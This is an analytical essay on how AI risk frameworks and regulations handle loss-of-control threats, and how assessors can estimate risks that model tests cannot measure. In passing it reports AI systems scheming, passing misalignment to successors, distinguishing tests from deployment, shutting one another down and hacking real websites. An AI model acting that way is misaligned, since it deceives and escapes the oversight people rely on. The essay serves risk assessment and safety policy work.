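The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, and that harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The danger must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely match the potential for harm.

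Three categories met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI placed several other abilities relevant to loss of control in a second group for further research. These included working autonomously for long periods, copying itself and adapting, underperforming on purpose, and undermining safeguards.

Because a danger must be measurable to qualify for the closest attention, a pathway that no model test can inform will never qualify, however dangerous it is. Companies are sensible to base firm commitments on things they can measure, since nobody can check a promise to stop at an undefined point. But gradual disempowerment fails this condition, and because it is slow, it would also have trouble meeting the condition about immediate or irremediable harm.

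The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It defined levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out that deception or evasion would help achieve a goal. The first level applied once a model had enough situational awareness and stealth that the company could no longer rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. The proposed safeguard at that level was automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind described this approach as exploratory. The framework also set levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

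Both frameworks cover what a model can do, but neither has a category for what happens when people rely too much on a model that behaves well or when many agents interact.

A company with a framework may also not analyse the risk in detail for each release. Redwood Research found no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk in Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1, although the company acknowledged some related concerns in the card. According to Redwood, only Anthropic's risk report on Mythos had explicitly discussed the danger that misalignment could spread while a model is in use.

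### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Code requires more than model tests. Developers must gather evidence from sources other than the model, such as published research, past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews. They must describe scenarios in which the harm could occur, model how it would unfold, and estimate its probability and severity. After release, they must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. Of these duties, monitoring is the most likely to reveal changes that happen after a model has passed its tests.

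It is less clear whether the Code covers passive loss of control. The Code defines loss of control by whether humans can still direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the model to misbehave. A hospital that could no longer function without a model might well be unable to shut it down in practice. But the causes the Code lists are traits or behaviours of the model, such as misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. It does not list people's dependence on AI. A developer acting in good faith could therefore assess only active loss of control.

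The Code also requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, including risks to society as a whole, so a developer could identify gradual disempowerment as one of them. The AI Act makes this harder because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. Cheaper models that many companies offer might cause much of the displacement of people from institutions, in which case no single developer would clearly be responsible for assessing it.

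California's Senate Bill 53 is narrower because it defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The incidents it names include a model evading the control of its developer or user. A loss of influence spread over decades is not a single incident, so the definition excludes it however much harm it does.

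The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews evidence for governments and sets no rules, draws similar boundaries. It discusses jobs and human autonomy, including people's tendency to trust automated systems too readily, in sections separate from the one on loss of control. Those sections contain much of the evidence about passive loss of control, but do not present it as part of an assessment of whether humans could lose control. The report also warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what happens in real use, and that models have become better at telling tests from deployment.

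### An attempt to list more pathways

A risk report's list of pathways may be incomplete, and an outside group can try to extend it. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) collects pathways by which humans could lose control when a company uses AI to do its AI research. The main concern is that a misaligned system could pass its misalignment on to its successors. Apollo drew on existing scenarios, including some from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and on its own expertise.

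The map applies to a highly capable, misaligned AI system that a company uses for AI research and that is inclined to scheme, which means acting covertly in pursuit of its own goals. Apollo does not assume that the system performs every action perfectly or unnoticed. This makes the map useful to defenders, because they could interrupt a pathway at its imperfect steps.

Apollo's map includes only pathways in which the AI system itself takes the actions that lead to loss of control. It excludes cases where a manager grants too many exceptions or a ministry hands over its work because the AI does it well. The condition about scheming also excludes agents that break a rule because their software dropped the rule. The map therefore adds detail to a threat model that developers already study but does not cover slower or more social ones.

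Apollo Research invites readers to send in mechanisms and safeguards it has missed. This is a better check on completeness than a company's own statement that it can think of nothing else. Comparing independent lists could also show roughly how much is missing, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals in one catch turn up in the next.

Suppose one team lists 8 pathways and another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 8, or three quarters. If it also found three quarters of all pathways, there are about 13 (10 ÷ 0.75). The two lists together contain 12, so about one is missing from both. This estimate works only if the teams think independently. Apollo built partly on Anthropic's work, and researchers in the field read the same scenarios. They probably overlook some of the same pathways, which would make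 the estimate too low.

### Which threat models the documents cover

The table compares the August risk report, the versions of the two company frameworks described above, and the EU Code.

| | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI's framework | Google DeepMind's framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden action by one system | Eight pathways | Self-improvement tracked, related abilities under study | Instrumental reasoning and automated AI research | One of four risks that developers must assess |
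| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | Only if a developer identifies it as a further risk |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Incidents reported, but no separate pathway | No category | No category | Collusion and conflict between models listed as tendencies to consider |
| Post-deployment value drift | Partly, through context-dependent misalignment | No category | No category | Partly, through monitoring after release |
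| Main evidence | Model tests, monitoring, records of use, staff judgement | Capability tests | Capability tests | Model tests, research, incident data, forecasts, risk modelling |

Anthropic's treatment of groups of agents is the most uneven. The August report describes agents that shut one another down and agents that adopted another agent's doubts from a shared notebook, so the company has evidence from its own computers of how agents affect one another. Yet the report uses the same eight pathways as in February, when Anthropic considered collusion as one way a model might undermine its alignment assessment. An incident that fits no pathway can make the company more cautious overall, as the recent cybersecurity incidents did, but the analysis has no obvious place to record the incident's implications.

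The EU Code has the broadest coverage because it calls for evidence from outside the model. But its coverage of gradual disempowerment depends on developers volunteering for more work. Only a company that names this as a systemic risk would have to decide how much of it is acceptable and show that its model stays within that limit.

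## How should a risk estimate handle what tests cannot measure?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of the whole risk, including the unmeasured risk, which comes from pathways that no test result bears on. Anthropic's division of total risk allows for pathways outside its list of eight but doesn't estimate their risk. A short calculation shows how much that missing estimate can matter.

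### A worked estimate

All the figures in this example are invented. Before any testing, an assessor puts the risk of loss of control at 2 percent for the tested pathways, such as self-exfiltration, and at 3 percent for the untested ones, such as gradual disempowerment. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to loss of control is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 4.9 percent

The company then runs its tests and gets a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.2. This lowers the odds for the tested pathways from 2:98 to 0.4:98, a probability of about 0.4 percent. The likelihood ratio for the untested pathways is 1, so their probability stays at 3 percent.

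| | Tested pathways | Untested pathways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2% | 3% | 4.9% |
| After a clean test (likelihood ratio 0.2) | 0.4% | 3% | 3.4% |
| After a clean test ten times as strong (0.02) | 0.04% | 3% | 3.0% |

The first test lowers the total by about 1.5 percentage points. A test ten times as strong, which might take years to develop, lowers it by less than half a point more. If the company had promised not to release a model with a risk above 2 percent, no test of these pathways could bring the total down to that limit.

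Even weak evidence about the untested pathways would help almost as much as the stronger test. If the company ran its first test and also studied how customers connect their agents, and that study had a likelihood ratio of only 0.9, the estimated risk from untested pathways would fall to 2.7 percent and the total to 3.1 percent.

The two groups of pathways may not be independent. A model that takes forbidden shortcuts when working alone may also be more willing to join other agents in taking them. A clean test would then lower both figures a little. But a clean test can also lead people to delegate more. If that raised the untested risk from 3 to about 4.6 percent, the total would return to 4.9 percent.

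### When the argument behind the estimate is wrong

The figure for the tested pathways depends on an argument, which may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report provides only P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning holds. Suppose a report puts that risk at 0.01 percent. A reader is 95 percent confident that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be 1 percent if it were not. These numbers are also invented. The reader's estimate is then:

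(0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0006

The reader's estimate is therefore 0.06 percent, six times the company's figure, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If more tests led the company to halve its figure, the reader's estimate would hardly change. If an outside review instead raised the reader's confidence to 99 percent, the estimate would fall to 0.02 percent.

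The correction matters mostly when the stated risk is very low. If the report's figure had been 1 percent, the same doubts would have left the estimate at 1 percent. By contrast, the legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so the chance of a mistake determines almost the whole estimate.

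Ord and colleagues assess an argument's soundness by its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. For an AI risk report, the theory might be an account of how misaligned systems behave, and the model would include the list of pathways. A reader who is 98 percent sure of the theory, 98 percent sure of the model if the theory holds, and 99 percent sure of the calculations is 95 percent sure of the whole argument.

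Their example of a faulty model is Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test. The designers predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. A risk report that leaves out an important pathway would be wrong in much the same way.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An American particle accelerator ran for five years on a safety analysis that put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then found a gap in the analysis. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only have observed a planet that survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year. The reader therefore has to estimate separately the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed,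 P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to find.

A second, independent argument reduces the dependence on that number, because both arguments would have to fail for the conclusion to fail. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would decay, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge that made them easy to rule out, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed stars astronomers can still see. Anthropic's arguments from inability and from no tendency are less independent, since the second partly relies on the first.

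An assessor who uses the formula also has to avoid counting a missing pathway twice. If a report argues only that eight pathways are safe, a dangerous ninth does not make the argument unsound, so the assessor needs a separate estimate of the risk from it. If the report argues that the total risk is low because the eight cover everything, a dangerous ninth does make the argument unsound, and P(not A) already includes that possibility.

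### How nuclear analysts handle missing scenarios

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. To estimate a reactor's risk, they list the events that could start an accident, trace how each could develop, and add up the frequencies. The estimate leaves out anything missing from the list. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call the resulting doubt "completeness uncertainty" in their guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*.

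Analysts who estimate a plant's risk separate the gaps they know about in their model from those nobody has noticed. The model may leave out earthquakes, for instance, or accidents during a shutdown. It also usually leaves out the effects of ageing equipment and of how staff are organised, because analysts have not agreed on how to model them.

Suppose an operator wants to change how a plant works, and its risk model has a known gap. Drouin and colleagues give it three options:

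- Extend the model to cover the missing scenarios.
- Narrow the change so that it does not affect them. If the model leaves out fires, the operator can leave alone all the equipment the plant relies on in a fire.
- Show that even the worst credible version of the missing scenario would add a negligible amount of risk.

An analyst can sometimes dismiss a hazard, such as an avalanche in a desert, without any calculation. But if an operator leaves a relevant gap without good justification, the Commission's staff will probably reject the application. The staff also want more justification as the estimated risk gets closer to the acceptable limit.

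AI developers could use all three options for some pathways. For example, a company that runs at most 30 agents on a closed network can set an upper limit of 30 on the number of agents a bad habit could reach. The third option does not work for gradual disempowerment, because the worst credible outcome is permanent and nobody can show that its probability is negligible.

None of the options works for a gap nobody has noticed, because an analyst cannot set a limit on a scenario nobody has thought of. Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections for such gaps, such as safety margins. A reactor's containment building, for instance, helps hold back radioactive material no matter what started the accident. The closest equivalent for an institution that depends on AI might be a staff that can still do the work without it. Such precautions lower the risk but don't help an analyst estimate how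 large it is.

### Restricting the claim to what was tested

A developer's simplest option is to state that its risk rating covers only the pathways it tested. This needs no new evidence, and outsiders can check the statement against the list of tests. But releasing the model exposes people to the untested pathways too, so a government deciding whether to allow the release still lacks an estimate of their risk.

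The nuclear version of this option is stronger because the operator narrows the change itself as well as the claim. Similarly, a developer that had never tested its agents in groups could block copies of its model from exchanging messages, and would then have a good reason to leave their interactions out of the estimate. The developer cannot enforce such a limit once anyone can download the model. The limit also does little about gradual disempowerment, which depends on how much a whole society uses AI from many companies.

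### Adding a term for unmeasured risk

A developer could instead add an explicit figure, as in the worked estimate. It could base that figure on how far past risk estimates fell short. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett did this in their NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

One study found that just before the space shuttle's 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger disaster, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. The hidden risk was therefore about four times the known risk. Rockets follow a similar pattern. Across the rockets in the study, 28 percent of early launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7 percent of all launches. Engineers fixed many of the hidden faults as failures revealed them, and the probability of losing a vehicle typically halved after about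 40 flights.

From such records, Benjamin and colleagues derived guidelines for how much hidden risk to assume. These are some of them:

| Type of system | Hidden risk as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | 0 |
| New system with familiar technology, little time pressure, and safety ahead of cost | About 1 |
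| New system with new technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| New system with technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 |

Advanced AI would probably belong in one of the last two rows, but the multiples are too uncertain to carry over directly. Part of the support for a factor of four comes from nuclear power. A 1975 study predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and by the end of 2012 there had been three accidents in about 15,000. That is four times the predicted rate, but three accidents are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from slightly below the prediction to about 12 times as high.

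Estimating the hidden risk as a multiple of the known risk also causes a problem when a test lowers the estimate of the known risk. In the worked estimate, a multiple of four would put the hidden risk at 8 percent before the clean test and 1.6 percent after it, even though the test provided no evidence about the hidden pathways. Benjamin and colleagues justify using a multiple by noting that repairs often protect against more than the fault that prompted them. After the Columbia disaster, for example, crews began inspecting the shuttle's surface in orbit for foam damage, which also helped them find damage from tiny meteoroids. A clean test does not repair anything, so an assessor should not apply the multiple to a figure that fell only because of testing.

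Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, avoid a fixed multiple. They start with a belief about how likely the whole system is to fail from any cause, and work out what the known causes leave unexplained:

unknown risk = (total risk − known risk) ÷ (1 − known risk)

An assessor who initially believed that the total was 4.9 percent and the tested part 2 percent would get the 3 percent used above. For a new rocket, engineers can base their belief about the total on a long record. Even the most reliable rockets have failed about once in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would doubt a claim that a new design fails less than once in 500. Assessors have no comparable record on which to base a total for loss of control.

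The estimate of total risk also has to change with the evidence. If the assessor kept it at 4.9 percent after the clean test, the formula would raise the unknown risk to about 4.5 percent, even though a clean test of one pathway is no reason to think the others are riskier. Everett and Dezfuli therefore revise their belief about the whole system when they learn about its known risks. They can also account for a long period without failures, which would barely change a standard estimate built up from known causes.

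### Asking experts

Without a long record, most of these numbers have to come from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Such judgements can be badly wrong. In 1982, a consulting firm used engineering judgement to put the risk of losing a shuttle crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. Benjamin and colleagues cite a later analysis that put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. That figure comes from a model built with hindsight, but the flight record also contradicts the firm's estimate. The crew died on two of the shuttle's 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. A 1983 estimate that made more use of data came much closer, at 1 in 35.

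The estimate also depends on how the assessor combines the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the unmeasured risk at 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 20 percent. The median is 3 percent, but the average is 5.9 percent. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the better figure for a decision, even though it depends heavily on the highest answer. The assessor should publish all five answers so that readers can see this.

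Experts can show some skill by predicting things that will soon be known, such as how many of next year's serious AI incidents will involve several agents. Accurate forecasts would be a reason to give an expert's judgment more weight on related questions. They would be weaker evidence of skill at estimating the chance that a society loses control over decades, because nobody will be able to score that estimate in time.

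### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Experts cannot estimate the risk from a pathway they have overlooked. Hazard analysis is a way to search for pathways by examining the people, rules and software around a model. Carlucci and colleagues used three hazard analysis methods to study a typical AI company.

They first considered breaking each pathway into steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities. They rejected this because researchers have no established way to divide loss of control into steps, there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate frequencies, and propensity evaluations are not yet reliable enough to provide the probabilities. They also rejected methods that trace an accident to one broken part or one triggering event, because a gradual loss of control may have neither.

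The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, treats a company's published safety rules as a design and looks for missing parts. The researchers combined public documents from several developers and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents specified who could expand a model's deployment, but not who could restrict it, who could pause a model, or who had to report incidents. A company may have settled these matters internally, but outsiders cannot check that, and no test of the model would show it.

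In the second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts diagram who controls what and the feedback each controller receives. They then ask when an action, or the lack of one, would be dangerous. For example, a monitor that takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm may work as designed and still be too slow to stop an agent. In the third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, analysts look for dangers that arise when small variations in normal work combine, such as when a busy week for reviewers coincides with an unusually large batch of code.

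These methods need people who know how the company really works. Different analysts may draw different diagrams and find different hazards, and the methods produce no probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues also analysed only the company, not what happens to the society that uses its models.

Extending the analysis beyond one company is difficult. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary workplace chatbot that combines parts from several companies. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. This brief complaint ends up as a formal report after one part adds messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a third produces a crisis response.

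Neumann and Singh want auditors to test models and also examine how such parts affect one another. But each company usually sees only its own part, and an agent that chooses its tools as it works may create a new combination of parts every time.

### Modelling how the system changes

Hazard analysis can identify a slow process without showing how fast it moves or where it leads. For that, an assessor can use a dynamic model, which describes how each period's conditions produce the next. Take an invented ministry with 100 officials who can do its work without AI. Each year, a tenth of the remaining skilled officials leave, and the ministry trains some new ones:

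skilled officials next year = 0.9 × skilled officials this year + newly trained officials

If the ministry trains ten people a year, the number of skilled officials stays at 100. If it trains five, the number slowly falls towards 50, and if it trains two, towards 20. Suppose the ministry needs 40 skilled officials to keep running when it switches the AI off. The ministry falls below 40 after 14 years if it trains two a year, but never does if it trains five.

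The outcome depends on whether the ministry trains more or fewer than four people a year, so an assessor would learn more from its training records than from another test of its AI model. But a small error can reverse the forecast, and the true threshold would change if officials lost their skills through lack of practice or if 40 turned out to be too few.

The model gives the outcome for each number of people the ministry might train. To get a probability, the assessor also has to judge how likely each number is, and the result is only as reliable as that judgement. If there is a 30 percent chance that the ministry will train fewer than four people a year for decades, there is a 30 percent chance that it will eventually be unable to work without AI.

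An assessor can at least check the model long before the ministry reaches the danger point. With two new officials a year, the model predicts about 78 skilled officials after three years. If a count finds only 65, the model has left something out. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check for catastrophic risks in general. If a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, assessors can compare those predictions with how often the accidents happen.

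### Tracking warning signs

Governments use warning levels for threats such as terrorism. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a similar scale for loss of control of AI. The scale tracks seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and drift in a model or its behaviour. It has five warning levels, which rise from a baseline of zero.

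| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of loss of control in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
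| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

The scale lets companies and officials agree in advance on what they will do at each level. It requires monitoring after release and a shared way of reporting incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that loss of control may happen in a way nobody has foreseen, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond.

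The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to assign a level. It began in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but the target was a real company, and measurable harm belongs to Level 4. It is also unclear whether a case must meet all of Level 4's conditions or only some.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic discovered only by searching old records that its models had hacked real websites, so a rise in the warning level could come from better monitoring. An assessor turning the level into a probability has to allow for this when estimating the level's likelihood ratio.

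Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to develop gradually as models gain influence over society and the economy. But all seven of their signs concern what AI systems do, not how much people depend on them. A country could remain at Level 0 even if honest, obedient models had left its officials unable to work without them. To detect gradual disempowerment, the scale would need more signs, such as how many officials can still do their work without AI.

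The table gives examples of how an assessor could apply these methods to the three threat models that tests of a single model provide little evidence about. It leaves out the explicit term and expert judgement, which an assessor can use for any of the three threat models.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Multi-agent dynamics | Post-deployment value drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the use as well as the claim | Keep some decisions with people | Block messages between agents | Switch off memory between tasks |
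| Hazard analysis | Find services with no human backup | Map which agents can reach which | Find monitors built for an older model |
| Dynamic model | Number of skilled staff over time | Spread of a forbidden practice | Growth of harmful memories |
| Warning sign | Staff fail a day without AI | Agents adopt another agent's forbidden proposal | The model scores worse than at release |

### Is a term for unmeasured risk arbitrary?

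A sceptic could object that the 3 percent in the worked estimate is arbitrary. Someone could write 30 percent to stop the release or 0.1 percent to let it go ahead, and no test of the model would prove either figure wrong. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability might seem to justify any precaution. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the worry about tiny figures, but it does not show that the claimed probabilities are right, because they are themselves judgements.

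Ord and colleagues responded to a similar complaint, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so would not destroy the world. They replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The risks are less evenly balanced in decisions about AI, but an assessor should still count the unmeasured risks of both acting and not acting. If one company delays a release, for example, customers may turn to a less careful competitor.

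Benjamin and colleagues point out that leaving the margin out of a risk estimate amounts to assuming that the hidden risks are small. A margin of zero therefore needs as much justification as a margin of 3 percent.

An assessor can best answer the sceptic by saying in advance which observations would raise or lower the figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor puts the risk from multi-agent dynamics at 1 percent, and a company agrees to monitor 100 large networks of agents for six months. The assessor writes down a 70 percent chance of seeing a forbidden practice spread if the pathway is dangerous, and a 10 percent chance if it is not.

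| Result after six months | Likelihood ratio | Revised risk |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden practice spreads | 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7 | 6.6% |
| No forbidden practice spreads | 0.3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 | 0.34% |

The average of the two revised figures, weighted by how likely each result is before the monitoring starts, has to equal the original 1 percent. An assessor who would raise the estimate after an incident must therefore lower it, at least a little, if six months pass without one. Leaving it unchanged would break the rules of probability, and others could point this out.

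Nuclear regulators already use a version of this. When a plant wants to relax special requirements for some equipment, nobody can predict exactly how much less reliable it will become. Drouin and colleagues describe an approach in which the operator assumes that failures will increase by a certain factor and shows that the risk would still be acceptable. The operator then monitors the equipment to check that failures don't increase by more than that. They add that this works only if the plant can measure performance and will collect enough data to judge it.

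The second condition is the main difficulty for gradual disempowerment. A year of figures on hiring or on conversations with chatbots would probably have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the estimate would stay near the assessor's first guess for a long time. In that case, it is better to give a range. If the untested risk in the worked estimate could be anywhere from 1 to 6 percent, the total after the clean test is between 1.4 and 6.4 percent. A company with a limit of 10 percent could go ahead with the release anywhere in that range. With a limit of 2 percent, it could not tell whether the release was acceptable, and repeating the same tests would not help.
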